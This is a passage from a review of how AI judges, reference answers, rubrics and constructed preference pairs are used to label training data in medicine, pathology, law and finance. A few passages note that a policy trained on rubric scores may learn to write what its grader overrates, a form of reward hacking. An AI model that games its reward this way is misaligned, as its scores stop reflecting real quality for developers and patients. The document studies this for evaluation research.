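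With only fifty pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 76% to 94%, so the true rate is uncertain but probably well above the rates in dietetics and science. The task was easier in some ways, because pairing the best reply with the worst removes most of the close calls, and a reader can see whether a short reply is kind and gives clear instructions. The standard was also different, a majority of three instead of a single expert.

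The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with an AC2 of 0.415. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth rater raised the AC2 slightly, to 0.438, so the model must have agreed with individual experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Developers in other fields could also keep only the pairs with a wide gap in scores, though this won't help if the annotator scores the wrong quality.

### Closer to laypeople than to experts

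The German audit of clinical judges cites a finding that AI judges agree more closely with laypeople than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues measured this by giving their questions to ten lay users per field, recruited online. GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80% of the time in both fields, compared with 64% for the dietitians and 60% for the psychologists. When GPT-4 was told to act as an expert, its agreement with the lay users fell to 76%.

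The figures suggest that GPT-4 and the lay users tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 picks the better answer in 70% of the dietetics pairs, as in the table above. If its errors were independent of the lay users', even lay users who never made a mistake would agree with it only 70% of the time. Greater consistency among lay users than among experts therefore can't explain agreement of 80%. A developer who checked GPT-4's labels against lay opinion would find support for many labels that a dietitian would reject.

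Szymanski and colleagues suspect training is the cause, since developers tune most models on lay raters' preferences. Shared ignorance could have the same effect, because neither GPT-4 nor a lay reader may notice that dietary advice is out of date. The study can't separate these explanations. It also tested only one judge on 25 questions per field, so the 16-point gap in dietetics amounts to four questions.

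Some further evidence suggests that experts and general users reward different things. Zhao and colleagues compared their results with those from Search Arena, a similar website for answers based on web searches. Users there favoured answers with more citations about equally whether or not the citations supported the text, while the researchers on SciArena favoured more citations only when they did. An AI annotator with the tastes of a general user would teach a policy to add citations, but not to make sure they are relevant.

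However, experts' preferences should not always decide the label. In the panic study by Lee and colleagues, three people with counselling backgrounds and three with experience of panic or anxiety disorders compared the trained counselling model with GPT-4o. The counselling professionals preferred the trained model 66% of the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. The people with personal experience were evenly split, at 42% each, and gave more weight to empathy. The groups answered slightly different questions, with the professionals choosing the reply that was more appropriate for a panic attack and the others choosing the one they would want during an attack. Both are reasonable aims for a counselling model, so developers have to decide whose preference the label should record.

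### Marking one criterion at a time

AI judges do better when experts have already split the judgement into small questions. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria each. A criterion might ask whether the answer discusses a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question. On 101 tasks, two experts and three AI judges marked whether the answers met the criteria:

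| | Average kappa with the experts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. On either measure, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used a similar format but found a clear gap between human experts and model judges. Its 38 annotators, who worked in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, each with about 15 to 60 criteria. When two more specialists marked 1,127 of the items again, agreement was very high: Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. The best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 78.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored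 75.4%. These scores are macro-F1 minus a penalty for favouring some models' answers over others.

Macro-F1 and kappa are different scales, but in *PRBench* a macro-F1 of 0.80 went with a kappa of about 0.60, so the kappa for the judges in *ProfBench* was probably far below 0.912. GPT-4.1 scored similarly as a judge in both studies. It appeared to match an expert in *PRBench* partly because the experts there agreed with each other much less than those in *ProfBench*. A further expert check found the *PRBench* criteria valid 93.9% of the time, so most of the disagreement was probably about whether a given answer met them.

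The format may help the judge because each criterion already contains some of the expert's knowledge. One criterion in *ProfBench* requires an answer about a vaccine fund to state that breaking the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A judge can check for that statement without being able to explain why it matters. If it had to choose between two whole memos on the fund, it would have to identify the missing point itself.

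*PRBench* and *ProfBench* tested models from 2025, and current models may agree with experts more often. Developers of expert benchmarks already use newer models as judges. In *ICBCBench* (2026), which covers financial research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores each report against 12 to 16 detailed criteria. Financial experts drafted the criteria, GPT-5.4 refined them, and financial experts then reviewed them. But a newer model is not always a better judge, as GPT-5's result on the researchers' votes shows.

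### Where a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can determine whether an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues give the examples of competition mathematics, where each problem has one known answer, and programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. A short script can also check whether a text follows an instruction to use a certain word five times. A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

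In all these tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Wang and colleagues compare this to a sudoku, which may take an expert a long time to solve but which anyone who knows the rules can check. If one of two programs passes the tests and the other fails, the developer can label the pair without an annotator. However, tests can miss a bug, and a proof assistant can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. An AI annotator may still be useful for judging what these checks don't cover, such as whether the code is easy to read.

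A program can check only parts of a legal or financial answer, such as whether a cited case exists or whether the figures in a valuation are calculated correctly. An annotator needs legal knowledge to tell whether the case applies to the client, and financial knowledge to tell whether the valuation assumes a plausible growth rate. An annotator that couldn't have written a sound answer may also lack the knowledge to recognise one.

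As with clinical text, AI labels should therefore be most reliable when the annotator can find the decisive fault by running a program or checking the answer against a text in its prompt, and least reliable when the choice depends on professional judgement of the whole answer. The evidence fits this fairly well. AI judges matched the experts on single criteria in law and finance, but fell well short of them on whole answers in dietetics, mental health and science. The comparison is loose because the fields, judges and measures all differed. The panic study is an exception, as GPT-4o usually agreed with the majority of the experts even though no program can check whether a reply is empathetic.

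Mechanical checks also make it easier to assess an annotator. A developer can take a thousand AI labels on pairs of programs, run the programs and count how many labels favour one that fails over one that works. To check labels on legal advice, the developer would have to pay lawyers to read the answers, and the lawyers might disagree with each other about as often as with the AI annotator.

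## Reference answers and rubrics written by experts

Before trusting an AI annotator in an expert field, developers need to know whether it can judge answers it could not have written. If it can't, its labels will be least reliable on the hardest questions, which are often the most useful ones for training a policy.

There is a good argument that a model can judge answers it couldn't produce, because checking is often easier than producing, as with the sudoku. A model that can't diagnose a lesion may still notice that a report describes the same tumour as benign in one sentence and malignant in the next. The argument applies when the flaw is visible in the answer itself or when the annotator has something to check the answer against. An annotator that can't interpret the image of the skin lesion has neither advantage, because both diagnoses are coherent and it has nothing to check them against.

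### Judging questions that the judge got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges need to know the answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, such as how to account for a lease, and spent about an hour on each question and its reference answer. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict.

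Five of the six models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair that contained one correct and one incorrect answer. These were the judges' kappas with the human verdicts:

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert's reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert's reference |
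|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge graded less well on questions it had itself answered wrongly, but a human-written reference removed most of the difference. Asking the judge to write its own reference first did not help on those questions. GPT-4o's kappa fell to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference, presumably because it was then grading correct answers against a wrong one.

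The recovery suggests that the judges mainly lacked the right answer. Questions that a model gets wrong may also be harder to judge for other reasons, such as long or confusing answers, but adding a reference to the prompt would not remove those difficulties. The recovery may be somewhat inflated, because the human annotators had used the same reference answers.

Knowing the answer was neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for judging responses well. Llama's kappa of 0.39 on questions it had got wrong is clearly better than guessing. Some of the incorrect answers probably had visible flaws. Llama may also have known some of the answers but slipped when answering, since each model answered a question only once, while its judgments were the majority of five attempts. When GPT-4o marked answers one at a time without a reference, its kappa was only 0.46 even on questions it had answered correctly.

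People without specialist knowledge can also judge answers if they have the right reference text. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about statutes. Two of the researchers rated answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them, and reached a kappa of 0.88. The paper notes that the task did not require specialised legal expertise.

### Reference answers that a model wrote

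An hour of expert time per question is expensive, so it would help if experts could check a model's answer instead of writing their own. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges in the study by Krumdick and colleagues had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.46 when given no reference. The researchers conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it.

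*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this method to complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases. Seven models answered 25 common patient questions. Three specialists rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.77 and the next-best model's averaged 3.53, so the researchers used GPT-4's answers as the references and tested six AI judges on the other 150.

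With these references, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.66 or 0.69 without them (the paper gives both values). The references helped some weaker judges more, raising the correlation from 0.18 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1-14B and from 0.41 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B, but they did not raise it for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4 may have gained less because the references contained only what it could already produce.

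Any error the physicians missed in GPT-4's answers became part of the references, and GPT-4 may well share that error when it acts as a judge. The researchers acknowledge this risk but point out that GPT-4 also agreed well with the physicians without the references. Even with the references, it gave high scores to some well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease arises or whether it is inherited. How much expert time this saves depends on how often the references are reused. Three specialists read seven answers to every question to obtain 25 references, but each reference can then help label any number of answers to the same question.

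A reference answer does not remove disagreement between experts. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score answers about cancer treatments from 1 to 5, using the correct comparison between the treatments as a reference. Two clinicians scored 100 of the same answers. On open questions that asked for a comparison, GPT-4o differed from the clinicians' consensus by an average of 0.31 points when the clinicians agreed with each other and 1.82 points when they did not. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since a consensus between two conflicting scores is doubtful. Still, a judge is much more useful as an annotator if it errs mostly on contested cases rather than clear ones.

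### Wrong references and narrow ones

Reference answers need checking, because a wrong one can be worse than having none. MT-Bench supplies GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. When they edited correct references to make them wrong, the judges' kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without any reference.

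Occasionally a judge detected that an edited reference was wrong and marked the answer correctly anyway. But a judge can also override a correct reference with a wrong judgment, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) attributes to the judge's own knowledge. This appears to have happened in the rare-disease study, where GPT-4o scored one of GPT-4's answers, about whether a lymphatic disease is hereditary, 50 times. The physicians had given this answer full marks, and it was apparently also the reference, yet GPT-4o gave it the lowest possible score in 34% of the runs.

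Medical references also go out of date. The *MedKIT* benchmark contains 6,196 treatment comparisons from studies published between 1960 and 2026, and its premise is that new trials change what a model should recommend. A developer who reuses an old reference could penalise a model for following newer evidence.

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect items. On 500 pairs, it was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. Part of the reference's advantage came from the test's design, because correct answers repeated the reference. On summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference summary led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase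 was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

Answers in medicine and law often resemble those summaries more than an accounting exercise. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, is designed to allow for this. Its AI judges receive the case, a reference solution and the essay, and are told to credit deviations from the solution only if they are legally sound. This is fair to unusual but valid arguments. The reference reduces how often the judge has to rely on its own legal knowledge, but the judge still needs that knowledge to recognise such arguments.

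### Splitting one judgement into many checks

A rubric is usually less restrictive than a reference answer, because it lists what a good answer should contain and leaves the rest open. The writer, who may be an expert or a model working from an expert's answer, gives each criterion points according to its importance, with negative points for serious faults. An AI judge then marks the criteria one by one.

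*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual way to turn these marks into a score:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j p_j \, m_j}{\sum_{j:\, p_j > 0} p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The denominator sums only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1 and a harmful one can score below 0.

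For the skin lesion, a pathologist might write the five criteria below. Suppose the long report, which diagnoses a trichoepithelioma, now also states that the growth does not reach the edge of the sample.

| Criterion | Points | Long report | Short report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses basal cell carcinoma | 5 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the clefts around the nests | 2 | No | No |
| Says whether the growth reaches the edge of the sample | 2 | Yes | No |
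| Describes nests of small dark cells | 1 | Yes | No |
| Calls the lesion benign or advises no further treatment | −5 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | | **−0.2** | **0.5** |

The short report wins, and the judge can decide this without looking at the image because the pathologist has put the diagnosis into the criteria. A criterion such as "the diagnosis fits the image" would require the judge to diagnose from the image.

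The label depends heavily on how the pathologist wrote the rubric. If every criterion counted equally and the last one were missing, the long report would meet two of four criteria and the short report one, so the label would wrongly favour the long report. Under the third criterion, a report gets 2 points for any statement about the edge, even a false one. If the growth does reach the edge, the pathologist could fix this by changing the criterion to "Says that the growth reaches the edge".

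Like other pointwise scores, rubric scores can supply preference labels or serve directly as the reward during reinforcement learning.

### HealthBench and its graders

HealthBench, which DeLucia and colleagues also used, applies this format to 5,000 conversations. OpenAI published it in 2025 with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, and a GPT-4 model marks the answers. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 76.1% of the criteria concern something an answer should contain and 22.5% something it should avoid. In the other rubrics that the paper used, only 8.6% of the criteria concerned something to avoid.

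Judges still make mistakes on individual criteria, and different models tend to make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model. The decision model made 92 errors on HealthBench. The general-purpose models made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items, about twice the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous criteria or debatable reference verdicts. Even so, a vote among several models would probably remove fewer errors than a vote among independent raters.

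### Rubric scores as a training reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train language models in medicine and science. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o classed each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

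The researchers tried two ways of scoring answers. One was a weighted sum over the criteria, much like the formula above. In the other, which worked better overall, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this second method did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than one trained on 1-to-10 scores that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%.

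A second experiment shows more clearly where the gains came from. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, which already had rubrics written by clinicians, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's 1-to-10 score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
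| Judge's score with a model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge's score with a model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |
| Judge's score with the clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference or a rubric alone raised the score by about 8 percentage points, and a rubric based on a reference raised it by 12. The reference helped because it gave the judge correct information. The reason a rubric written without one helped as much is less obvious. In a comparison of several models as rubric writers, even rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. Perhaps dividing an answer into points makes it easier to judge, or perhaps HealthBench itself rewards answers that cover a list of points, and training on any reasonable rubric teaches a policy to cover more of them.

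Another reason for caution about the gains is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the HealthBench answers. If the policy learned to write things that GPT-4o-mini overrates, its HealthBench score would rise along with its reward. This objection applies less to the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where the correct choice is fixed in advance, but that gain is much smaller and concerns science questions.

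Later work has tried to make rubrics cheaper or more adaptable. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces a separate rubric for every question with reusable criteria and selects those that fit the question. Policies trained this way scored higher on HealthBench than policies trained on rubrics that a model generated for each question, and about as high as those trained on the physicians' rubrics. They also did best on a second medical benchmark with different sources and criteria, which suggests they had learned more than HealthBench's style of marking. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from the physicians' criteria and adapts the rubric for use in training. Each of its configurations was trained only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

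### What a rubric can miss

A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. In the weightlifting example from the study by DeLucia and colleagues, an answer that left out the warning about weights falling on the abdomen would lose no marks if the rubric had no criterion for it. A policy can also learn to satisfy the listed criteria without improving in other respects. Fixed, general criteria are especially likely to leave gaps. Gunjal and colleagues found that a generic list, with items such as "response is concise", worked worse than rubrics written for each question. A longer rubric gives some protection. In their tests, a full set of criteria led to a score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for the essential ones alone.

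Expert knowledge still seems to have mattered in the second experiment, even when it reached the rubric through a reference answer. The model's rubrics, written from reference answers, led to a score of 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for the clinicians' rubrics. The clinicians' rubrics might have been expected to do much better, because clinicians also wrote the criteria for the test. But when the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was only 32.0%.

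Models may be weaker at writing the criteria that penalise dangerous mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from the model's rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard to write because anticipating how an answer will go wrong often takes human experience.

One of their own rubrics shows what can happen if the penalties for pitfalls are too small. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric offers 22 positive points, including 5 for applying the formula, 3 for using the patient's data and 5 for recommending the safe dose. An answer that fails to mention the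 risk of overcorrection loses 1 point.

Suppose one answer repeats the patient's data, applies the formula and recommends all 780 mEq, about five times the safe dose. It earns at least 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points. Another answer consists only of "about 150 mEq over the first four hours" and earns at most 5, so the dangerous answer would receive the preference label. In training, the researchers replaced these points with fixed weights for the four classes of criteria. With those weights, the dangerous answer would get about 32% of the available reward and the safe one either 19% or 36%, depending on how the judge interprets the criterion on overcorrection.

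A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives a single score could notice the overdose and mark the answer down heavily. But it would be relying on its own sense of what matters, when the rubric was supposed to supply that. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a Thai bar-exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion but left out the decisive provision. Three AI judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. One of them wrote in its justification that the missing provision was decisive, but still classed the reasoning as acceptable.

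Developers can instead make some criteria disqualifying, so that an answer with a dangerous fault loses the comparison whatever else it contains. Experts would have to decide which faults are that serious, and they may not agree. The three human examiners gave the same Thai answer scores of 1, 7 and 8.

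## Preference pairs built without asking a general-purpose judge

Developers can create a preference pair by deliberately making a worse version of an answer, so no annotator has to compare the two. If they take a correct report on a skin lesion and change "basal cell carcinoma" to "trichoepithelioma", they know the original should be preferred. The label is sound as long as the original answer was right and the change made it worse. To ensure both, developers may rely on a pathologist, a reference answer, another model or just a prompt.

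### How EAGLE makes its pairs

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE*, built preference pairs for pathology without a general-purpose judge. They argue that proprietary models often lack the specialised knowledge to label pathology, that sending images to an outside company risks a data leak, and that labelling by pathologists costs too much at the necessary scale.

They started with a small vision-language model they had tuned on example pathology questions and answers. This model wrote the preferred answer in each pair. Its prompt described it as an AI assistant specialising in pathological diagnosis and called for a high-quality answer.

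The method for producing the rejected answer depends on whether the image shows a tumour. Four specialised image models classify each patch of the image as tumour or normal by majority vote. If there is a tumour, a program masks part of the image and the language model answers again, with a prompt asking for a low-quality but relevant answer. The description doesn't specify whether the mask hides the tumour or everything around it. If there is no tumour, another program picks out the medical terms in the preferred answer and in the dataset's reference answer. It replaces terms found in both answers with terms found only in the reference, and the language model then smooths the wording.

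This produced about 150,000 pairs for DPO. The trained model then wrote a new set of pairs, and the cycle repeated. The table shows recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer:

| Test set | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 13.53 | 13.96 | 15.80 | 15.80 | 13.24 |
| Quilt-VQA | 55.84 | 64.14 | 66.42 | 66.89 | 65.22 |
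| Quilt-Red | 49.37 | 63.43 | 64.95 | 65.33 | 62.85 |
| Quilt-NoRed | 52.78 | 62.07 | 64.21 | 64.53 | 62.60 |
| **Average** | **42.88** | **50.90** | **52.85** | **53.13** | **50.97** |

Ding and colleagues recommend two or three rounds and suspect that the fall in the fourth comes from overfitting.

The average makes the improvement look broader than it was. Quilt-Red and Quilt-NoRed reuse a subset of the Quilt-VQA questions, with and without red circles on the images, so three of the four rows are closely related. On PathVQA, the largest gain was 2.3 points, and the score after the fourth round was lower than the starting score. Sun and colleagues had gained 1.5 points on the same test using GPT-4o's labels, though they started from a different model.

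Recall also does not penalise extra words. DPO trained the policy to favour answers written to a "high-quality" prompt over those written to a "low-quality" one. If the preferred answers were usually longer, the policy may have learned to write more and so to include more of the reference words. Ding and colleagues mention that the preferred answers often contain more explanation than the references.

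In one experiment, they used random noise instead of the tumour votes and term swaps to produce the rejected answers. The average after one round was 49.92, compared with 50.90 for the original method. About seven of the eight points gained in the first round therefore did not require the four pathology models or the medical terms.

### Where human experts come in

Most of the "experts" behind the words "expert-guided" in EAGLE's name are models. The "expert-verified" answers are those the model wrote in response to the specialist prompt, and the "pathology expert panel" is the four image models. The only human expert mentioned is a "pathological expert", whom the appendix credits with wording the prompt for preferred answers. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports that anyone checked a sample of the pairs.

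The appendix does include a human evaluation, but of the trained model. Five "users" of unspecified expertise ranked the answers of five models on 84 cases. EAGLE came first in 193 of the 420 rankings. Quilt-LLaVA, an earlier pathology model, had the next most first places, with 105.

The evaluation did use a general-purpose judge. GPT-4 picked the winners in one comparison of the models and scored their answers in another, where EAGLE averaged 69.5 and Quilt-LLaVA 68.8. In the second comparison, EAGLE scored higher in all nine branches of pathology listed in the main results. Quilt-LLaVA scored higher in the other five, including skin and kidney pathology, which appear only in the appendix.

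If the pairs are not checked, wrong labels can enter in at least two ways. The preferred answer may be wrong, because it comes from a model that makes serious mistakes. In Ding and colleagues' opening example, the tuned model describes an image of bone as a cyst. The model could also diagnose the skin lesion as a trichoepithelioma when asked for a good answer and as a carcinoma when asked for a poor one. The panel of four image models would not prevent this, because both lesions are tumours and the panel votes only on where tumour is.

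The term swaps can also fail to make an answer worse, because the replacement terms come from the correct reference. Suppose the reference mentions inflammation and fibrosis (scarring), but the preferred answer mentions only inflammation. The swap could replace "inflammation" with "fibrosis", which is just as true. Ding and colleagues intended the swaps to create plausible errors, and many probably do.

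They used the model's answers as the preferred ones, rather than the reference answers, because they considered the model's answers clear, accurate and more detailed. This gave the policy fuller explanations to learn from, but removed the best available guarantee that the preferred answer was right.

### Starting from a known correct answer

In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2024) use the reference answer from a medical dataset as the preferred answer. To get a rejected answer, they sample several answers from the model being trained, and GPT-4o picks the one that conflicts most clearly with the reference. If none is wrong enough, GPT-4o writes a false answer. The method still uses a general-purpose model, but that model doesn't need to read the image because it only has to compare texts.

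In a second kind of pair, the two answers are identical and the images differ. A specialised visual tool marks the area that seems to contain the disease, and a program covers that area with noise. Training then makes the correct answer more probable with the clean image than with the damaged one. For the skin lesion, the policy would learn to make "basal cell carcinoma" more probable when the nests and clefts are visible. Pairs that differ only in their text teach this less directly, because a policy can often tell a good text from a bad one without the image.

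Zhu and colleagues also gave the pairs different weights in DPO. They suspected that a policy learns little from rejecting absurd answers, such as a gallstone in a lung. Three medical language models therefore discuss how clinically meaningful each rejected answer is, and their score sets the pair's weight. The models receive only the text, so they can detect absurd errors but not plausible statements that contradict the image. For pairs with damaged images, the weight is the visual tool's confidence score for detecting the lesion.

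The selection of rejected answers partly works against this aim, because GPT-4o looks for the clearest conflict with the reference, which will often be the easiest error to notice. The weights may correct for this afterwards, but they would have less to correct if the method chose subtler errors.

Zhu and colleagues compared their pairs with pairs made by the method of Sun and colleagues, in which GPT-4o chooses between two answers from the policy. The fairest version of the comparison first tunes the policy on the reference answers, so that both methods start from a model that has seen them. These are the results on two sets of radiology questions, with recall for open questions and accuracy for closed ones:

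| Training | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers only | 50.5 | 65.6 | 31.4 | 64.3 |
| Then pairs chosen by GPT-4o | 52.7 | 66.7 | 33.7 | 64.7 |
| Then MMedPO's pairs | 55.2 | 75.2 | 34.0 | 67.6 |

The gain on SLAKE's closed questions is large, and longer answers don't earn extra credit on closed questions. The other differences are small. On VQA-RAD, whose usual test set has 272 closed questions, three percentage points amount to about eight questions. MMedPO's pairs also show the policy the reference answers again, which is an advantage separate from how its errors are constructed. So the comparison favours pairs anchored to a correct answer over pairs chosen by GPT-4o, but it doesn't show why. All the test sets contain radiology images, so the result may not carry over to pathology.

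As in EAGLE, the specialised placement of the damage seems to matter less than one might expect. When Zhu and colleagues spread noise over the whole image instead of the suspected lesion, scores fell by less than half a point on three of their four test sets. The weights made more difference, raising the average score on SLAKE from 55.7 to 57.6 for the pairs with false answers, and on a set of chest X-ray reports from 11.0 to 15.7. They had almost no effect on another set of X-ray reports.

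### Wrong answers written by pathologists

Preference labels are most reliable when an expert writes both answers. *PathOPEN*, the dataset on which two AI judges graded wrong answers poorly, contains 309 open questions. For 201 of them, the same pathologist wrote both a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Each of the 157 multiple-choice questions yields four more pairs, one for each wrong option.

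A policy can't easily separate the correct answers from the wrong ones by length, because on open questions the correct answers average 23 words and the wrong ones 21. In an independent check, other pathologists gave full marks for reasoning to about 95% of the correct answers, including the correct multiple-choice options.

Even the wrong answers that pathologists produced weren't always subtle. Naeem and colleagues report that, for open questions, 17% of the ratings of wrong answers were near misses, 44% were moderate misses and 39% were far misses. For multiple-choice options, 61% of the ratings were far misses. Developers could use these ratings to select harder pairs, but Naeem and colleagues hold the full rating tables separately from the public dataset.

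The main weakness is the small number of pairs. EAGLE has roughly 750 for every open question in *PathOPEN* that has both answers. Two pathologists at one institution collected the cases over three months and favoured interesting ones, so many diagnoses are missing or appear only once or twice. Naeem and colleagues suggest using the answers as preference pairs but report no such training, so it's unknown how much a policy would learn from a few hundred good pairs. The pairs might be more useful for testing AI annotators, because an annotator that can't choose the right answer here should not label similar cases.

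### Extending a few clinicians' choices with a model

Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment*, used a small number of expert choices to shape a larger dataset. GPT-4V, an earlier vision-language model from OpenAI, wrote questions about biomedical images and two answers to each. Clinicians chose the better answer, accepted both or rejected both. The researchers included these choices as examples in GPT-4V's prompt when it generated the main dataset, and also used the choices to train a smaller model that selected the best of the generated material.

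The selection model needed more data than the clinicians had supplied, so GPT-4V scored further examples against a clinician-written list of faults, such as recognition errors and missing information. The training data contained 400 GPT-4V preferences for every clinician preference, so Cui and colleagues gave each clinician preference more weight. With the best weight, the selection model matched clinicians' labels 66.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% when both sources had the same weight.

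That best figure is probably somewhat too high. Cui and colleagues tried ten weights on the clinician-labelled test set and reported the highest result, and the scores vary irregularly from one weight to the next. Even if the figure is accurate, the model's preferences differ from the clinicians' in a third of cases. They still matched the clinicians' more closely than GPT-4V's did, which suggests that the few real choices helped.

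The finished dataset contained examples for the policy to imitate, not pairs for DPO. On open questions about biomedical images, a policy trained without the clinicians' choices scored 64.2, and one trained with them at both stages scored 68.6. However, GPT-4V gave those scores, and it had also written the training data and supplied most of the preferences behind the selection. On PathVQA's open questions, the full method had a recall of 39.7%, compared with 38.8% for an earlier model of the same size trained without clinicians' choices.

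Methods like this can teach a policy what clinicians find useful, such as a specific question about the lungs instead of a generic one about the type of scan. They offer less protection against diagnostic errors. If GPT-4V misreads a slide in both of its answers, the clinicians can reject the pair, but most of the data is reviewed only by a model that imitates them.

### Automatic metrics and checkable answers

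Radiology archives are another source of labels because they hold chest X-rays together with the reports radiologists wrote at the time. A program can compare several reports from the model being trained with the radiologist's report and label the closest one as preferred. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses automatic report metrics in this way to train chest X-ray models without further human feedback.

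The label is then only as good as the metric. A metric that counts shared words gives almost the same score to "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", though the first describes a collapsed lung and the second rules it out. A metric that compares medical findings should tell the two apart, but it can still get an unusual phrase wrong. A policy trained on its labels may then learn to write phrases that the metric scores too highly.

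The radiologist's report can mislead too. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so a policy that learns to match their reports may describe changes since a scan it never received. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to suppress these invented comparisons. Constructed pairs suit this fault well, because the developer knows that a policy given only one scan must have invented any comparison with an earlier one. A similar scheme for pathology would have the same problem Ge and Qiu met, since a written report may describe tissue that isn't on the slide.

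Developers don't need preference pairs for questions with a single correct answer. If the question is multiple choice, a program can give the reward by comparing the chosen option with the correct one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Patho-R1*, trained a model on 3.5 million image-text pairs and 500,000 examples of written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning.

Such a reward is hard to dispute, but it covers only the final choice. A policy that picks "basal cell carcinoma" after describing clefts that aren't in the image gets the same reward as one that describes the real ones. A correct guess from the wording of the question also gets the same reward, and Patho-R1 can answer some questions correctly without the image.

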